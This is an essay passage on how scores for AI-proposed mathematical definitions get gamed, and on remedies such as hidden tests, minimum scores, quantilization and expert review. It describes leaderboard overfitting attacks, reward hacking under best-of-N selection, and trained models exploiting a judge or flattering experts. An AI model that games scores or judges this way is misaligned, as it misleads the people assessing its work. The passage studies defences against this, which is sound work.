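The formula matters less when something other than the user decides whether the definition worked. If a thousand copies of a prover attempt a thousand different problems, a proof checker decides whether each attempt succeeded, so the trial does contain a thousand results. But the copies all work the same way, so the results may not hold for other models or for people.

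### Hidden problems

Hiding the test problems stops a system from designing a definition around their answers, as long as it can't break into the software that stores them. But the system can still infer the problems from the scores.

In the earlier trial with 200 problems, luck alone shifted a definition's gain by about 6 problems. Suppose nobody at a laboratory has seen those problems, but the laboratory submits 1,000 useless variants of a definition to be tested on them and keeps the one with the highest score. If luck affects each variant independently, the prover will appear to solve about 19 more problems with that variant than without it. That is more than the gain of 16 that looked convincing for a single definition, and it would vanish on new problems.

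One defence is to reveal less, as in Blum and Hardt's Ladder rule, where the tester announces a new score only if it clearly beats the previous record. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives another method, with a proof that people who use it to check many hypotheses on one hidden test will not overfit the test, even if they choose each hypothesis in light of earlier results.

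These defences weaken when a test reports several scores. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, asked how large a hidden test must be to stay accurate after k submissions. If the number of criteria is fixed, the size only has to grow with the logarithm of k. If the number of criteria grows in proportion to that logarithm, the size has to grow with the square root of k. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by about 32.

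Allouah and Duchi also attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks, using thousands of submissions and only the feedback that a restricted leaderboard would give. When the leaderboard reported a single overall score, the attacker came first on the hidden test but not on fresh data in 49% of trials on average. This rose to 95% when it reported results for separate tasks. This is a problem for definitions, which have to be judged separately for each goal, because revealing more about what a definition is good for makes the test easier to exploit.

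Ordinary competition seems much less harmful than a deliberate attack. Allouah and Duchi cite an analysis of more than a hundred machine-learning contests that found little severe overfitting from repeated scoring. They leave open how often normal development runs into the weakness they found. A program that submits thousands of definitions and is trained on the scores may resemble the attacker in their paper more than it resembles a contestant.

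Replacing the problems regularly is the safest defence, but somebody has to write the new ones, and scores from different years are then hard to compare. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) points out that secrecy also becomes less effective as people work out what earns rewards, and that it reduces trust. A proposer who loses on a hidden test can't check whether the problems tested the definition fairly.

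### A later verdict

A library can accept a definition provisionally and decide later whether to keep it. This mainly helps when a definition scored well by luck. When the score's errors had twice the standard deviation of the values, the top scorer of 100 candidates had an average value of 1.12. If two years of use reduced the errors' standard deviation to that of the values, that average would rise to 1.77.

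Manheim also suggests fixing part of a measure only after people have acted, which can make gaming harder. A library's maintainers could announce that they will consider use, trial results and reviews, but set the weights only at the end, so that proposers don't know which to inflate. Whoever sets the weights could then favour some proposers, so Manheim recommends choosing someone who is not directly involved.

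Two years is a long time to wait for a verdict when training a program, because the developers will probably have replaced the model that proposed the definition by then. If a program proposes 50 definitions a week and each verdict takes two years, 5,200 definitions are always waiting. If the library can find people to try only 10 of each week's 50, the number that nobody has tried grows by about 2,080 a year. Rejecting these at the deadline would mean rejecting them because there weren't enough testers.

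Rejecting a provisional definition also takes more work once other definitions have been built on it. Removing it doesn't make any theorem false, but someone has to rewrite everything that mentions it.

The most serious difficulty is that people will build on whatever the library contains, so a mediocre definition can pass its review because it was accepted in the first place. When two rival definitions are both plausible, the library's maintainers could choose at random which to accept and, over many such pairs, measure how much use acceptance brings by itself. The drawback is that they would choose the worse definition about half the time.

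### Several scores at once

A proposer may find it harder to inflate three scores than one, but how much harder depends on how the laboratory combines them. The table shows three invented definitions, scored on a scale where a good definition typically gets 50.

| Definition | Theorem count | Trial on problems | Independent use | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly useful | 60 | 65 | 55 | 60 |
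| Specialized | 20 | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| Padded | 200 | 5 | 5 | 70 |

The padded definition has the highest average, although it does badly on every score except the one that is easiest to inflate. If the laboratory requires at least 30 on each score, the padded definition is disqualified and the broadly useful one wins. For the padded definition to qualify, its proposer would have to make it help a prover and attract independent users, which is much harder than adding theorems.

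The minimum also excludes the specialized definition, which did best in the trial, and it could exclude a good definition of "planet" for the same reason. Capping every score at 100 is less strict. It lowers the padded definition's average to about 37 and leaves the specialized one at 50. But padding still helps under a cap, because it could raise the theorem count of a mediocre definition with 40 on every score to 100, tying it with the broadly useful one at an average of 60.

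Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, discusses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that shows why a minimum helps. Resources are limited, and a proxy leaves out some of the features that people value. Maximizing the proxy then pushes every feature it leaves out to the lowest possible level, because anything spent on them could have gone to the features it includes. In Neth's example, the true value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and the budget requires

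2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The total of x and y is highest, at 6.64, when both are about 3.32. Someone who maximizes x alone drives y to 0 and gets a total of 4.25. Requiring y to be at least 2 raises the total to 6, and requiring it to be at least 3 raises the total to about 6.58.

However, a laboratory can set a minimum only for something it can measure. If none of its scores measures how well a definition explains things, a definition can pass every minimum and explain nothing. Using several scores may not help if they share a weakness. Theorem counts, PageRank and compression are all calculated from the same library, so a program that can add to the library can raise all three. Manheim similarly notes that testing students in more subjects doesn't help if they cheat on every test. Limits also tend to become targets. In an example Manheim quotes, regulators capped airline crews' working hours, and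 airlines began scheduling crews as close to the cap as possible.

### Searching less hard

The remaining statistical remedy keeps the score but limits how strongly anyone optimizes it. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called her version *quantilization*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks options from a trusted source by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The source might be what a human would plausibly do or, for definitions, what mathematicians would plausibly write.

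Picking from the top fraction q of options makes any option at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the source. If options do harm that the score misses, averaging k in the source, the quantilizer's average hidden harm is therefore at most k/q. For example, if a definition from the source wastes half an hour of readers' time on average, one from the top tenth wastes at most 5 hours on average, and one from the top hundredth at most 50. A maximizer has no such limit, whereas the quantilizer's holds even if all the hidden harm is concentrated in the highest-scoring definitions.

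In the earlier example, one candidate in a thousand was padded, and it outscored all the others. The next table shows what a quantilizer would get from that source.

| Picks at random from | Chance of a padded definition | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| Top 10% | 1% | 0.78 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 1.09 |
| Top 0.2% | 50% | 0.75 |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | 0.00 |

Quantilization with the top 1% gives the best result in the table, but it is only slightly better than the 1.01 from generating 100 candidates and keeping the highest scorer. Neither method makes any option more than 100 times as likely as it would be without selection. Taylor proved that quantilization gets the highest expected score for a given limit on this increase. But most of the protection comes from the limit, and a laboratory can get nearly all of that protection by stopping the search early.

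Someone still has to decide when to stop optimizing the measure. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that selecting harder past a certain threshold lowers the true reward. The threshold depends on how the score fails, and finding it requires some measurements of true value. Softer selection also limits the pressure, by spreading the choice over several high scorers. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that, in models that control robots, selecting from more candidates increasingly favours overestimated ones, and then tests softer selection on these models.

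Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee requires a limit on how far the score can underrate an option. If the score can underrate options without limit but overrate them only by a limited amount, either copying the source or maximizing the score offers a better guarantee. Carey also trained programs on three simulated tasks whose scores could be raised by cheating. Quantilizers did better than maximizers on all three, but clearly beat plain imitation of human players on only one.

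Quantilization limits good surprises as strictly as bad ones. If one definition in a million from the source is as important as Riemann's concept, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing such a definition on each try. Quantilization therefore suits a laboratory that wants steady, modest improvements better than one hoping for a new branch of mathematics. The protection also weakens when definitions build on one another. Choosing three in a row from the top 1% can make a particular bad combination up to a million times as likely as in the source.

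### Expert judges

In Pinder's account, people who understand the goal compare rival definitions. They can notice failures that no score was designed to catch, as Lenat did when he watched Eurisko's heuristic run. But there aren't many such people. If each comparison takes two hours, twenty mathematicians who each give five hours a week can compare 50 pairs a week. At that rate, comparing all 1,225 pairs among 50 definitions would take them about half a year.

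Experts can help more by reading the top-ranked definitions than by reading a random sample. In a batch of 10,000 from the padded example, about ten are padded, and they take the top places. A random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 90% of the time. An expert who reads down from the top would throw out the padded ones in a few minutes and reach the best of the others, which has an average value of 1.72, compared with 0.00 for the winner when no expert is used.

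*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) similarly argues that a judge used in training can agree with experts on typical outputs and still overrate a few rare ones. In its tests, the model still exploited the judge after the judge was corrected with expert labels on the model's usual outputs, but labels on outputs chosen by a different sampling rule reduced the exploitation. Most real failures are harder to recognize than a hundred thousand theorems about the numbers between 3 and 10, so experts will need more than a few minutes to identify them.

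Experts can also be persuaded to overrate an idea, as their early ratings of AI-written research ideas suggest. Even if a laboratory hides the paragraph that promotes a definition, the proposer can still sway experts with flattering examples or a weak rival definition, so someone else should choose both. Even then, a program trained on the experts' verdicts will learn whatever sways them, and their approval will become another proxy for fruitfulness.

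### Definitions that survive optimization

One response is to look for a measure that doesn't fail when it is optimized. Wentworth (2022), in *Why Agent Foundations?*, argues that Goodhart's law is not inevitable, because some concepts have a *True Name*, a mathematical formulation robust enough to keep working as intended when people optimize hard for it.

The example is a device that might leak secrets by radio. Its designers could require that the leaked signal have zero correlation with the inner signal. If the inner signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the leak is its square, the correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper who receives a 0 knows that the inner signal was 0. If the designers instead require zero *mutual information*, the leak and the inner signal must be statistically independent, so no analysis of the leak can reveal anything about the inner signal.

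Wentworth's "acid test" for a True Name is to show, mathematically and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the formulation also has the other properties people expect of the concept. Mutual information does well on this test, but only for the channel it is applied to, so a device that leaks nothing by radio could still leak secrets through its power consumption.

Wentworth doesn't claim that every problem needs such a formulation. In a familiar story, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny ones, then rewarded it for their total weight and got useless lumps. Markets and reputation solved the problem of making good nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of either. Users could do the same for definitions, if they really are independent.

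Nobody has proposed a True Name for fruitfulness, and there are reasons to doubt that we could use one to score new definitions. Fruitfulness depends on the goal and on facts about the world, so even an exact formula for it would contain quantities that nobody knows when a definition is proposed. The formula might stop people from gaming the final assessment of a definition, but it wouldn't make that assessment possible any sooner.

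### Robustness and fruitfulness

A robust definition need not be fruitful. If someone asks a program for a number greater than 3 and less than 10, the program can't satisfy the words while defeating the intention, so the definition is robust, but it is almost useless.

A fruitful definition need not be robust either. Correlation is one of the most useful concepts in statistics, and psychologists could hardly test a new trait without it. But a lack of correlation fails as a definition of secrecy, because an eavesdropper will look for the dependence that correlation misses. Robustness matters only when somebody has a reason to exploit the gap between a definition and what people meant by it. Soter's μ has never had to be robust, because a planet can't act to raise its own μ.

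True Names still have something in common with fruitful concepts. Wentworth expects them to turn up in many different places, as fruitful concepts often do. A formulation that passes the acid test also comes with theorems, as Carnap wanted, and a proposer can't easily pad them because people knew which properties they expected before they saw the formulation. This makes the formulation fruitful for at least one goal, controlling something reliably, though it may not help with others.
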